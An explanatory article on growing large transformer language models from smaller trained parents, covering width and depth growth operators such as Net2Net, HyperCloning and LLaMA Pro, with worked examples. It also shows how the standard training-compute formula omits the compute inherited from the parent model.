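# Growing larger AI models from smaller trained ones, and keeping track of the compute they inherit

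## What it means to grow a trained model

Model growth means building a large neural network from a smaller trained one and then training the large network further. Developers usually start with random weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what a network learns, and adjust them over billions or trillions of words of text. To save computation, growth instead computes the large network's starting weights from the smaller network's trained weights. The smaller network is called the parent model, the larger one is the grown model, and the rule for computing the starting weights is the growth operator. What a growth operator can do depends on the network's architecture, which for language models is nearly always a transformer.

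### The parts of a transformer

A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden width. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the model's depth. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe this running vector as a residual stream. No layer replaces it. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. If h is the vector that enters a layer, the layer makes two additions:

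h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

The vector h″ then enters the next layer. The final vector equals the embedding plus everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added. A last matrix converts this vector into a probability for every possible next token.

The attention block moves information between positions in the text. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines it using three vectors per position, a query, a key and a value. The block compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the comparisons into weights, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Real models run several of these computations in parallel, each called a head. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix to get a longer vector, often four times as long, applies a simple non-linear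 function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to length d. The entries of the longer vector are the block's neurons.

A model's width and depth determine its size. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026), a report on a model grown in four stages, uses the standard approximation of 12Ld² parameters for L layers of hidden width d. Doubling the depth therefore doubles the parameter count, while doubling the width roughly quadruples it.

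Normalisation, which rescales a vector to keep its entries at a steady size, adds almost no parameters but matters a good deal for growth. The original transformer normalised after adding each block's output to the running vector h, an arrangement called post-norm. Many large implementations have since switched to pre-norm, which normalises the input of each block instead, according to *KiteNorm* (2026). *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes a more recent variant that normalises both the input and the output of the block, used in the open models Olmo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. If a new layer's blocks output zero, a pre-norm layer computes h + 0 and leaves h unchanged. A post-norm layer still normalises h again, which in general changes it. According to *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025), adding depth to a post-norm model causes an immediate and marked loss of performance,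 but the loss in a pre-norm model is limited. Widening a model is safe under either arrangement.

### Checkpoints and the cost of a run

At each training step, the model predicts the next tokens in a batch of text, the software computes how a small change to each weight would affect the error (the gradient), and an algorithm called an optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the weights. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of the next change. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. It often includes the optimizer state, such as Adam's running averages.

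Growing a model complicates the optimizer state, the second half of the checkpoint. A new matrix has no stored averages, and a widened matrix no longer matches its old ones, so the developer has to copy, convert or discard them. The optimizer state also takes up a lot of memory. Shravan fitted a model of about 120 billion parameters onto a single machine with eight processors, partly by training 2.26 billion added parameters instead of the more than 100 billion in the model's experts. This cut the optimizer state for that part of the model by a factor of about 45.

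The standard measure of what a run costs is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, derive the usual estimate in two steps. Running the model forward on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which yields the gradients, takes about twice as many. That makes six per parameter per token, and so

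C ≈ 6PD

for a model with P parameters trained on D tokens. The same formula stands in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). One of the European Commission's worked cases is a language model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens:

6 × (0.6 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

The formula leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text, but this usually makes little difference. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10²⁵. The simple estimate is about 6% lower.

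The annex also includes a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. It is more than six times the size of the 600-million-parameter model but took little more than half the compute. The size of a checkpoint is therefore a poor guide to the compute used to train it, and a model grown from a small parent can inherit a great deal of training.

The letter P needs more care in a mixture of experts. Such a model has many alternative feed-forward blocks, the experts, in place of the single one in each layer, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The remaining experts do no arithmetic for that token, so Erben and colleagues put only the active parameters into the formula. In a dense model, where every parameter takes part every time, the distinction vanishes. In Shravan's largest model it is enormous. The model stores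 118.67 billion parameters in all, with 460 experts of which the router selects 12, and only 5.93 billion parameters are active for any one token. Six operations per active parameter gives about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, and the stored total would have given twenty times that. (Even the lower figure is only a guide here. Shravan kept the expert weights frozen and trained small matrices beside them, and by Erben and colleagues' reckoning a frozen weight costs four operations per token instead of six.)

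### Growth operators

Write f for the function that the parent computes, from an input text x to an output, and G for the growth operator. The grown model at its first moment is then G(f). Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, define a function-preserving operator by the condition

G(f)(x) = f(x) for every x.

The grown model has more parameters than its parent, but before any further training it gives the same output on every input. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) describes growing a 12-layer transformer with 253 million parameters into a 48-layer model with 857 million. On a batch of text held back from training, the largest difference between the two models' raw output scores was 0.00. The algebra of the construction proves that the outputs match on every input, which a finite batch cannot do, and the test confirms that the code implements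 the algebra.

The same case shows why researchers usually exclude embeddings when they state a growth factor, which is the grown model's parameter count divided by the parent's. The layers quadruple, but the total parameter count rises only 3.4 times because the embedding table stays the same size. Liew and Kato exclude embeddings for this reason or a similar one, and when they double a model by widening it, they multiply the hidden width by √2.

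*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015), which introduced the condition that the larger network's outputs match its parent's, gives three reasons for it. The larger network performs as well as the parent immediately. Any later improvement is an improvement on the parent, which may not be true if growing has first made the network worse. And it is safe to train all the weights at once, because the new, random weights do not cause harmful updates to the old ones. These are good reasons to preserve the outputs, but doing so is not a requirement, and one of the most widely used operators does not preserve them.

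Two of the four broad ways to grow a transformer are expanding its width and expanding its depth. Width expansion adds neurons, hidden dimensions or attention heads, typically by duplicating existing ones and scaling down their outgoing weights so that the copies together contribute what the original did. Depth expansion adds new layers that start inactive. In *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling*, Cao, Wang and Aletras (2025) grew the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B to 48 layers and 11.5 billion parameters this way. They set the output matrices of each new layer to zero so that it adds nothing to the residual stream until training changes them.

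Stacking also adds depth, but with working copies of trained layers. If M stands for the parent's whole group of layers, a model stacked to twice the depth computes M(M(h)) where the parent computed M(h). The upper copy receives vectors that have already passed through all of M. These are quite unlike the vectors its weights were fitted to, so the output changes. Liew and Kato state that stacking does not preserve the function but works well in practice. The remaining method is upcycling, which copies or splits the feed-forward blocks of a dense model to make the experts of a mixture. This can multiply the stored parameters while increasing the active ones much less. Developers can combine these methods. Shravan's model began as a dense network of 1.78 billion parameters and grew through mixtures of 5 and 9 billion to its final size, gaining both layers and experts.

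### Neighbouring techniques

Several other techniques reuse a trained model without growing it. Fine-tuning and continued pretraining start from a checkpoint and train further, but every matrix keeps its shape, so the old weights and optimizer state still fit. Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. It transfers no weights and, as Shravan points out, usually goes from a large model to a small one.

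Chen and colleagues call the parent a "teacher" and the grown model a "student", which can be confusing because those words now belong mostly to distillation. They did try something close to distillation first. They trained a large, randomly initialized network to predict the values in the smaller network's hidden layers alongside its ordinary task. This gave no compelling speed-up, and they turned to copying weights.

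Merging combines the weights of several models into one new set, for instance by averaging checkpoints from a single run or models trained on different data. The merged model is usually no larger than the models it came from, but merging and growth can overlap. Erben and colleagues discuss mixtures of experts assembled from several separately trained models. Such a model combines its sources and is larger than any of them.

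### From cascade correlation to production models

Liew and Kato trace the idea of growing networks to Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere's 1989 cascade-correlation architecture, one of a family of "constructive" networks that add units during training. Cascade correlation froze the old units whenever it added new ones, to protect them from the disturbance. Net2Net removed the need for freezing in 2015. Google researchers developed it while working on image classifiers, because researchers were training many versions of a model in succession, each for up to a month, and throwing away every result but the last. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) mentions two lines of work that followed: Network Morphism (2016), which extended the idea to a wider range of structural changes, and LiGO (2023), which learns the growth operator that earlier work had designed by hand.

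In 2019, Linyuan Gong and colleagues applied growth to language models by training a shallow version of BERT, Google's text-encoding transformer, stacking its layers to make a deeper one, and repeating the process. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (Glocker, Kukk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the deeper models reached similar accuracy in fewer training steps. Shravan lists later released models that were grown, including SOLAR, which went from 7 to 10.7 billion parameters by duplicating layers, and Qwen1.5-MoE, which was upcycled from a dense model of 1.8 billion. By 2025, Meituan, a Chinese company, had used stacking for LongCat-Flash, a very large mixture of experts. Shravan calls growth an "open secret", something many laboratories do and few describe in usable detail. The list supports this for openly documented models, but there is less evidence for closed ones than the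 phrase suggests. Shravan cites OpenAI's disclosure that it extrapolated GPT-4's performance from smaller runs, but such a forecast doesn't require reusing any of the smaller models' weights.

### The compute that a fresh count leaves out

Growing a model makes it harder to work out how much computation went into it. The formula 6PD applies to one network of fixed size, and the natural place to start counting is that network's first training step, which for a grown model leaves out the compute spent training its parent. Glocker and colleagues trained a model of 180 million parameters on roughly 160 billion tokens, widened it to 572 million, and trained it on about 37 billion more. By the formula, the first stage took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the second about 1.3 × 10²⁰, so a count that began at the growth step would include less than half of the total. (Glocker and colleagues include the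 parent's share in their own figures.) The gap is much larger when the parent was heavily trained. If someone doubled the size of the 600-million-parameter model from the Commission's annex and trained the result on a further trillion tokens, the new run would take about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, some 5% of the total. The Commission asks providers in its guidelines to add the compute behind weights they reuse, but nobody could tell from the grown model's own parameter and token counts that there is anything to add.

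## Widening layers without changing the output

Net2Net's rule for widening a layer, duplicating neurons and scaling down their outgoing weights, is easiest to follow with numbers.

### Copying a neuron

Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons that feed one output. On a certain input their values are 3 and 4, and their outgoing weights are 0.5 and 1. The output is

0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 5.5

Now add a third neuron with the same incoming weights as the second. It receives the same inputs, so its value is also 4. If it took over the second neuron's outgoing weight unchanged, the output would jump to 9.5. Net2Net therefore splits that weight between the two copies, 0.5 each:

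0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.5

The two copies have equal values for every input, so the widened network's output always matches the original's. The division has to be applied to the outgoing weights, because the neuron applies its non-linear function after multiplying its inputs by the incoming weights. Halving the incoming weights would not, in general, halve the neuron's value.

To widen a layer from n neurons to q, Chen and colleagues keep the n originals and base each new neuron on an original chosen at random, with repeats allowed. If c neurons, counting the original, share the same source, each gets the original's incoming weights and its outgoing weights divided by c. For a matrix between two widened layers, they copy and divide weights to account for the first layer's new neurons, and copy weights without dividing them for the second layer's.

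They tested the rule on Inception, an image classifier. They first trained a narrow version, with about 30% of the usual parameters in most layers, and then widened it to standard size. The widened network learned faster than one padded with random neurons, and it finished as accurate as a standard network trained from scratch.

### Why exact copies stay copies

The drawback of exact copying is that the two copies stay identical during training, so the three-neuron network in the example can compute only what two neurons could. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, the gradient for each copy's outgoing weight is δ times the neuron's value, or 4δ. The gradient for an incoming weight is δ times the neuron's outgoing weight, times the slope of the non-linear function, times the input, and these factors are also the same for both copies. The optimizer therefore changes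 both copies in the same way at every step. The same is true with Adam if the copies start with equal running averages.

Training has to treat the copies differently. Dropout does this by switching off randomly chosen neurons at each step. Chen and colleagues accept exact copies when training includes dropout. Otherwise, they add a little random noise to every copy but the first, so the wider network only approximately preserves the original function.

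That price is avoidable. Give the copies outgoing weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.5 and 0.5:

0.5 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.5

The output still matches the original exactly, but the gradients for the copies' incoming weights are now in a 6-to-4 ratio, so the copies start to diverge at the first training step.

### HyperCloning's block matrix

Samragh, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Smart*, apply this idea to whole transformers. Their method, HyperCloning, turns every hidden vector x of the parent into (x, x), the same vector twice over. (It also works for three or more copies.) Each weight matrix must then take a doubled input to a doubled output. Given a parent matrix W, HyperCloning builds a matrix of four blocks:

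upper rows: [ W/2 + η₁ , W/2 − η₁ ]

lower rows: [ W/2 + η₂ , W/2 − η₂ ]

Here η₁ and η₂ are matrices of random noise with the same shape as W. Multiplying by (x, x) gives, for the upper half of the output,

(W/2 + η₁)x + (W/2 − η₁)x = Wx + η₁x − η₁x = Wx

and the lower half works out the same way with η₂. The noise cancels because the two halves of the input are equal. If they were different vectors x and z, a term η₁(x − z) would remain. The noise is therefore invisible at the moment of growth and comes into play as training pulls the halves apart.

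The η terms do not cancel in the backward pass. The gradient reaches the left half of the input through W/2 + η₁ and W/2 + η₂, and the right half through W/2 − η₁ and W/2 − η₂. The two sets of copies in the layer below therefore receive different gradients, just as the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produced different gradients in the small example.

Two matrices need only half of this construction. The embedding table's input, a token, does not get wider, so HyperCloning stacks two plain copies of the table. The last matrix turns the doubled vector into scores for a vocabulary whose size has not changed, so it uses only the upper rows of the construction.

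In practice, the noise mattered less than we would expect from this argument. Samragh and colleagues widened Pythia, an open model, from 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters using either the block matrix above or a diagonal arrangement (W in two opposite corners, zeros in the others), each with and without noise. All four versions preserve the function, and all four did better than a random start. The diagonal arrangement gained the least. Noise added almost nothing to the full block matrix, so they left it out rather than tune its strength.

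The noise-free copies should then have stayed identical, but the cosine similarity between the two halves of each row fell from 1 during training in most of the layers examined. Samragh and colleagues think the likely cause is randomness such as dropout. They also examined the singular values of the widened matrices, which indicate how many independent directions a matrix can act in. Half were zero at the start, as expected after duplication. After training, the singular values resembled those of a model trained from random weights, which is good evidence that the new capacity came into use, whatever made the copies diverge.

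### Heads, embeddings and normalisation

In a transformer, all layers add to the same running vector, so they must also use the same mapping between entries of the old vector and their duplicates in the widened one. *bert2BERT* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2021) extends Net2Net's rule to BERT and GPT models and expresses this requirement as constraints on the copying patterns of neighbouring matrices.

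An attention layer can be widened by adding heads or by enlarging them. Adding heads is easier because it only requires copying complete heads, with their query, key and value weights unchanged, and dividing the weights that lead out of them by the number of copies. Enlarging a head also requires correcting its attention scores. If the query and the key both double in length by repetition, their dot product doubles. A transformer divides this product by the square root of the head's size, which has grown from √d to √(2d), so the score becomes 2/√2 = √2 times too large. Because the block uses an exponential function to turn scores into attention weights, the larger scores would concentrate attention on fewer positions. HyperCloning scales the query weights by 1/√2 to compensate.

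Many small models use the same embedding table for input and output. Widening such a model is a problem because the input table needs plain copies of the embeddings, while the output matrix needs copies divided by two. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* gives the wider model a second table. With a vocabulary of 8,192 and a width of 512, this adds 4.2 million parameters, compared with 8.5 million in the entire parent model. Glocker and colleagues kept the shared table and rescaled the output while the model runs, as HyperCloning's published code does.

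Widening most often fails to preserve the output exactly because of normalisation. The vectors (3, 4) and (3, 4, 3, 4) have the same mean, 3.5, and the same variance. Duplicating every entry equally therefore gives each copy the same normalised output as the original, provided that the learned scale factors are repeated too. But (3, 4, 4) has a mean of 3.67, and every normalised entry shifts. The output changes in this way whenever some entries have more copies than others, which is unavoidable if the new width is not a whole multiple of the old.

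Widening a trained model can raise its loss only slightly. When bert2BERT widened a BERT model from 512 to 768, the loss rose from 1.67 to 1.70, which the paper attributes to normalisation. Setting the new weights randomly instead gave a loss of 6.45. Widening a model from 384 to 768, an exact doubling, left the loss unchanged at 1.89.

All this changes the shape of nearly every matrix in the model. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LESA*, regard width growth as less compatible with the software that spreads training over many processors than depth growth, which leaves the shapes alone. (A 2024 comparison by Wenyu Du and colleagues also favoured depth.)

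### Methods that give up the exact match

If identical copies are a handicap, a widened model might do better with new neurons that are only similar to the old ones. The second method in bert2BERT fills the added part of each matrix with weights from the next layer up, so the new neurons in layer 5, for example, come from layer 6. Neighbouring layers of a transformer perform related computations, so the borrowed weights are useful without being duplicates. The grown model's output no longer matches its parent's, and its initial loss is higher than with exact copying.

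Borrowing weights from the next layer nonetheless led to faster training than exact copying. In the bert2BERT experiments, training the 110-million-parameter BERT-Base from scratch took 7.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Starting from a parent of about half the size, exact copying reduced this to 5.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a saving of 30.4%, while borrowing from the next layer reduced it to 4.5 × 10¹⁹, a saving of 38.4%. Adding a lower-compute opening phase that updated only a few layers at a time raised the saving to 45.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that borrowing helps because it keeps the copies from being identical and because higher layers hold more advanced knowledge. Borrowing from the layer below also makes the copies differ but gave worse results, so that difference alone cannot explain the gain.

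LiGO, the learned operator that Wang, Panda and colleagues (2023) present in *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training*, makes every weight of the large model a weighted sum of weights in the small one. Without restrictions this is hopeless: a linear map from a single 512 × 512 matrix to a 768 × 768 one has about 155 billion coefficients. LiGO restricts the map to the form

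W_new = B W Aᵀ

where B mixes the old rows to make new ones and A does the same for columns. For the matrix just mentioned, A and B together have fewer than 800,000 entries. A further small table of coefficients blends layers with one another, which lets the operator add depth as well. About 100 steps of gradient descent fit the coefficients, and ordinary training then begins. Net2Net is the special case in which A and B only select, copy and divide.

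Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that LiGO saved 44.7% of the FLOP for training BERT-Base, 22.5% for GPT2-Medium, and 55% for a vision transformer. These models are very small by current standards, and the method requires an extra fitting stage.

### When a wider start pays

Savings like these are measured against training a model from random weights, and they usually leave out the compute used to train the parent. For example, Samragh and colleagues used HyperCloning to grow three open models and found that each reached the final accuracy of its randomly initialized counterpart 2.2 to 4 times sooner, averaged over ten tasks. One parent, OLMo 1B, had trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which is about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP by the formula 6PD. The grown model, with 2.9 billion parameters, trained on about 250 billion tokens, or about 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training the parent had therefore taken about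 three times as much compute as training the grown model. Samragh and colleagues still saved compute because they downloaded the parent for free, but a developer who had to train the parent specially would have used more compute on it than growing the model saved.

Samragh and colleagues also saw the grown models forget at the start of training, most visibly with OLMo, whose accuracy dipped before it recovered. Preserving the function guarantees the parent's performance only until training resumes.

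Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, asked how far a parent model can be widened before training from scratch works just as well. They trained eight-layer GPT-2-style models of 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10, 20 or 30 tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate on small models and used a standard scaling rule to transfer it to larger ones, so that neither approach benefited from better tuning.

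Their own operator doesn't try to preserve the function. It multiplies the parent's weights by 0.4, pads them with zeros to the new size, and adds random noise to every weight. Shrinking the inherited weights keeps the old neurons from dominating the new ones. The noise is needed because the new neurons couldn't learn if all their weights were zero. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero outputs zero, so its outgoing weights get no gradient. Because those outgoing weights are also zero, the incoming weights get no gradient either. In a test that grew a model from 32 million to 286 million parameters, the final loss was 2.46 with noise and 2.76 without it.

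The resulting model starts out worse than its parent but recovers within a few steps. It then did better than the function-preserving methods. In three comparisons with HyperCloning its loss was lower at every point measured. The gap was wide early on and small by the end: 1.67 against 1.69 in the largest case, growth from 77 to 287 million parameters. (That case multiplies the width by 2.5, so HyperCloning was not exact there either.)

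For each compute budget, Mallik and colleagues also estimated the largest growth factor at which the widened model beat one trained from scratch. The figures below are for a target model of 287 million parameters, widened with their own operator. A limit of 1 means no amount of growth helped.

| Compute budget (FLOP) | Limit if the parent is free | Limit if the parent's compute counts |
|---|---|---|
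| 1.65 × 10¹⁸ | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| 5.18 × 10¹⁸ | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| 7.54 × 10¹⁸ | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 9.90 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 | 1 |

The last row is the full run of 20 tokens per parameter. Growing a model by a factor of up to about 4.6 still beat training from scratch if the parent's compute wasn't counted, but had no advantage if it was. Net2Net did worse, and by the end of the run it had fallen behind training from scratch even without counting the parent's compute. These limits come from curves fitted to a handful of models, and some are imprecise, so the downward trend is more reliable than any single value. For example, resampling the data for the last row put the limit without the parent's compute at 4.2, with a standard deviation of 2.2.

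Mallik and colleagues advise growing by a factor of two and expecting gains mainly up to about 20 training tokens per parameter. Many current models are trained on far more. For example, the 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's annex had 60,000 tokens per parameter. If the gains keep shrinking as training gets longer, starting from a widened model would make little difference to the final quality of a model trained for that long, though it could still shorten the early part of the run.

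Glocker and colleagues, whose figures include the parent's compute, got results more favorable to growth. They compared three ways to teach their 180-million-parameter English model twelve other languages, from Swedish to Northern Sámi: train it on the new language without widening it, widen it to 572 million parameters with HyperCloning and then train it on the new language, or widen it and train it further in English before switching to the new language. They also trained a version of each on all the languages together.

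The small model was ahead at low compute because it used less compute per token. In the runs on all languages together, the directly widened model overtook it about halfway through and ended up matching the model that had additional English training, while using about 10²⁰ fewer FLOP. Widening in English first worked better for some of the languages with the least text (Northern Sámi, Shona and Zulu), because the directly widened models had too few tokens to make use of their new parameters. None of the 572-million-parameter models started from random weights, so the study compares growing a model with keeping it small, but not with training a large one from scratch, which Mallik and colleagues tested.

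Glocker and colleagues also measured how closely the models' internal vectors for a sentence matched those for its translation. In the directly widened model, this alignment rose at first, then fell after roughly 140 billion tokens, mostly in the middle layers. It did not fall in the other two models. The test scores did not reflect this fall, so two models with equal scores can differ considerably in their internal representations, depending on how they were grown.

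### Choosing among widened starts

A developer who can widen a parent model in several ways would like to pick the best without training every candidate. An obvious test is to compare each candidate's output with the parent's before training and choose the closest match. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* examines how well this works at a very small scale. The parent is a six-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and the candidates double its width from 256 to 512.

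Two candidates matter most. The first copies the parent exactly, duplicating both its weights and its optimizer state. The second places the parent in one half of the wider model and leaves the other half inactive at first. Padding a vector with zeros lowers its average size, which affects normalisation, so the weights that write into the running vector are multiplied by √2 and those that read from it are divided by √2. Both candidates preserve the function almost perfectly at the start, but only the first contains pairs of identical units.

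The study trained each for 16 or 128 further steps and scored it by the area under its loss curve, which rewards fast learning. Training used either a fixed data order without dropout or shuffled data with dropout. The study ran each combination of length and condition three times, with different parent checkpoints and random seeds.

The exact copy had a lower average loss per step in all six of the 16-step trials and all three of the 128-step trials with shuffling and dropout. In the three 128-step trials without them, its average loss was higher, by 0.031 in one trial and only about 0.005 in the other two, on losses of around 2.5.

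This pattern fits the argument about gradients. Duplicate units that stay identical hold the model back, but the effect takes time to show, and randomness in training removes it. The study changed the data order and dropout together, so its results don't show which was responsible. But shuffling the data gives both duplicates the same new sequence of examples, and therefore the same gradients. Only dropout treats them differently, so if broken symmetry is the explanation, dropout must be responsible.

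Comparing outputs before training identified the winner in seven of the twelve trials. The best candidates all match the parent almost exactly at that point, so the test can barely distinguish them. Measuring the same divergence from the parent during further training identified the winner in ten trials, and in the other two it picked a candidate that was only slightly worse. The study used one tiny architecture, one dataset and no repeated runs, so its results cannot establish which start is best for a large model. They do show that two widened models with practically the same outputs at step zero can train differently, because their weights and optimizer state can still be arranged differently.

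## Adding layers that start out doing nothing

A developer can insert new layers anywhere in a pre-norm model without changing its output, provided that the blocks in those layers output zero at first. Write one block's addition to the running vector as h + F(h), where F is the attention or the feed-forward block. Both blocks end by multiplying by a matrix, so F(h) = Vψ(h), where V is that last matrix and ψ(h) is what the earlier weights compute from h. If every entry of V is zero, F(h) is zero for every h. A gate, a single number α that multiplies the block's output, has the same effect when it starts at zero:

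h + αF(h) = h when α = 0

Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020) introduced the gate in *ReZero is All You Need* to train very deep networks from random weights, rather than to grow trained ones. They used it to train 120-layer transformers, and it made a 12-layer transformer converge 56% faster on a standard text dataset. Layers that start as the identity can evidently still learn, provided that some weights receive a gradient.

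### How an inactive layer begins to learn

Take a block with a single neuron. Its input is 2, its incoming weight is 1.5 and its value is therefore 3, but its outgoing weight is 0, so it adds nothing. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output is −0.4, meaning that a higher output would lower the loss. The gradients for the two weights are

outgoing: −0.4 × 3 = −1.2

incoming: −0.4 × 0 × 2 = 0

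With a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the outgoing weight to 0.12 and leaves the incoming weight unchanged. If the other numbers stay roughly the same, the incoming weight's gradient at the next step is −0.4 × 0.12 × 2 = −0.096, so the whole block is now training.

When a gate starts at zero, only the gate receives a gradient in the first step. That step can therefore only add or subtract a little of what the block already computes, whereas a last matrix that starts at zero can combine the block's values in any proportion. From the second step on, all the weights can learn under either method.

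Setting every matrix in the block to zero would prevent it from training, because no weight would receive a gradient. Zero-padded neurons in a widened model have the same problem. Bu (2025) classes all-zero layers as untrainable for this reason in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*.

Zeroing the scale factors of the normalisation in front of a block can cause a similar problem. *LLaMA Pro* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2024) explains this for Llama, whose feed-forward block multiplies two quantities that are both zero when the input is zero. A small change in the input changes their product by only a second-order amount, so the scale factors get no gradient. The attention block's output changes in direct proportion to small changes in its values, so this argument doesn't apply to it. That may be why Bu found that copied layers with zeroed normalisation still learned, though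 weakly.

Even a correctly zeroed block may not start learning, because the gradient for V is an average over training examples and can cancel out if they push V in opposite directions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantifying Depth Sufficiency in Residual Neural Networks* that a sufficiently small first step lowers the loss if and only if this average is not zero. They also measured the gradients at possible insertion points in trained networks of various depths. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the largest gradient had fallen to about 0.004 by 16 residual blocks, and further blocks brought little improvement. The proof covers only the first step, so it does not rule out later gains from noise in training.

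### LLaMA Pro and frozen parents

Wu and colleagues added layers to a model to teach it new subjects while keeping its old abilities. They divided the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B into eight groups of four and placed a copy of each group's last layer on top of the group. In each copy, they set the output matrix of the attention block and the last matrix of the feed-forward block to zero. The grown model had 40 layers and 8.3 billion parameters, and at first it computed the same function as its parent. They then froze the original layers and trained only the eight new ones on about 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics, which took 16 processors about a week.

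Frozen layers still have to run and pass gradients back, so freezing them saves only a third of their computation. At four operations per token for each frozen weight and six for each trained one, the run took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly three-quarters of it in the frozen layers.

The table compares the result with its parent model and with CodeLLaMA, which Meta made by training all the weights of Llama 2 7B on 500 billion more tokens. The scores are percentages.

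| Test | Llama 2 7B | LLaMA Pro | CodeLLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 46.9 | 47.9 | 31.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 78.6 | 77.9 | 60.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.5 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 13.1 | 28.7 | 33.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 20.1 | 33.2 | 41.4 |

LLaMA Pro became much better at programming and lost almost nothing elsewhere. Comparing it with CodeLLaMA exaggerates the benefit of freezing, though, because CodeLLaMA also trained on different data and over six times as much of it. Wu and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on legal texts. The model with eight inserted layers scored 75.1 on a legal test and averaged 56.7 on general ones, while ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model gave 70.6 and 55.0. Freezing the parent therefore preserved only 1.7 points of general ability, less than the 4.5-point advantage on the legal test.

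The position of the new layers mattered far more. Putting all eight at the top of the model gave a legal score of 61.0, while putting them all at the bottom gave 0.8 and lowered the general average to 29.4. Layers at the bottom change the input to every frozen layer above them, and the frozen layers cannot adapt.

Freezing also reduces the memory needed for optimizer state. In *Growing Transformers*, Bochkov (2025) trained three layers, froze them, added three more on top with random weights, and repeated this to reach nine. Only the newest layers and the output matrix were trained at any time, a total of 105.0 million parameters, compared with 180.5 million when all nine layers were trained together. The final perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) was 4.12, compared with 3.71 for training all nine together. The new layers were active from the start,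 and the loss jumped at each addition but recovered quickly. The higher final perplexity probably comes less from these jumps than from freezing layers before they could adapt to the ones above. In a longer run, Bochkov tried to reduce this effect by occasionally training small matrices beside all the frozen layers, but did no control run to show how much it helped.

### From 12 layers to 48

Freezing the parent gave much less protection in Dante Lok's July 2026 paper *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, which studied growth from 253 to 857 million parameters. Lok placed 36 copied layers after the original 12 and compared the two function-preserving ways to make them inactive at the start, which are to put a zero gate around each new layer or to set the output matrices inside it to zero.

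The parent had learned from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Using the gated version, Lok froze the old layers and trained the new ones on books, which raised perplexity on WikiText from 25.9 to between 92 and 93. When training moved on to computer code, perplexity on the books rose from 28 to between 437 and 481 in three runs. Lok also tried training all the weights on the books while mixing in some of the old text. This caused the most forgetting of WikiText, raising perplexity from 25.9 to about 127. Mixing in old text usually reduces forgetting, and Lok did not test other proportions, so this result is evidence only about the recipe tested.

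In the runs with frozen layers, the original 12 layers still computed exactly what they had before, but 36 newly trained layers came between them and the output. Removing those new layers would have restored the parent's function. LLaMA Pro's perplexity on a general text test, by contrast, rose only from 3.39 to 3.46. It had eight new layers spread among 32 old ones, and its training data included scientific papers and web pages as well as code. Any of these differences could explain the milder forgetting, and neither study separates their effects.

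Lok mainly asks how much capacity a model gains by growing. Growth added about 604 million parameters, but Lok measures capacity by counting the independent ways in which small changes to the new layers' gates can alter the output. Formally, this is the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the gates. At the moment of growth the count was 36, one per new layer, and small changes to a sample of the old weights could not reproduce any of these 36 effects. The count was still 36 after every later training run, including those that ruined the old knowledge. Lok concludes that forgetting need not mean a loss of capacity.

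That conclusion is sound, but the test is easy to pass. The count can't exceed 36, the number of gates, and it falls below that only if some layer has almost no effect of its own. The count also leaves out the output matrices, which receive gradients from the first step even when they start at zero. Layers with zeroed output matrices scored 0 at the start, because a gate has no effect on a layer that outputs zero, and 36 after training. A finer measure, which gives less weight to overlapping effects, came to 28.8 for copied layers and 35.7 for random ones, so copying adds some redundancy that the parameter count doesn't reveal.

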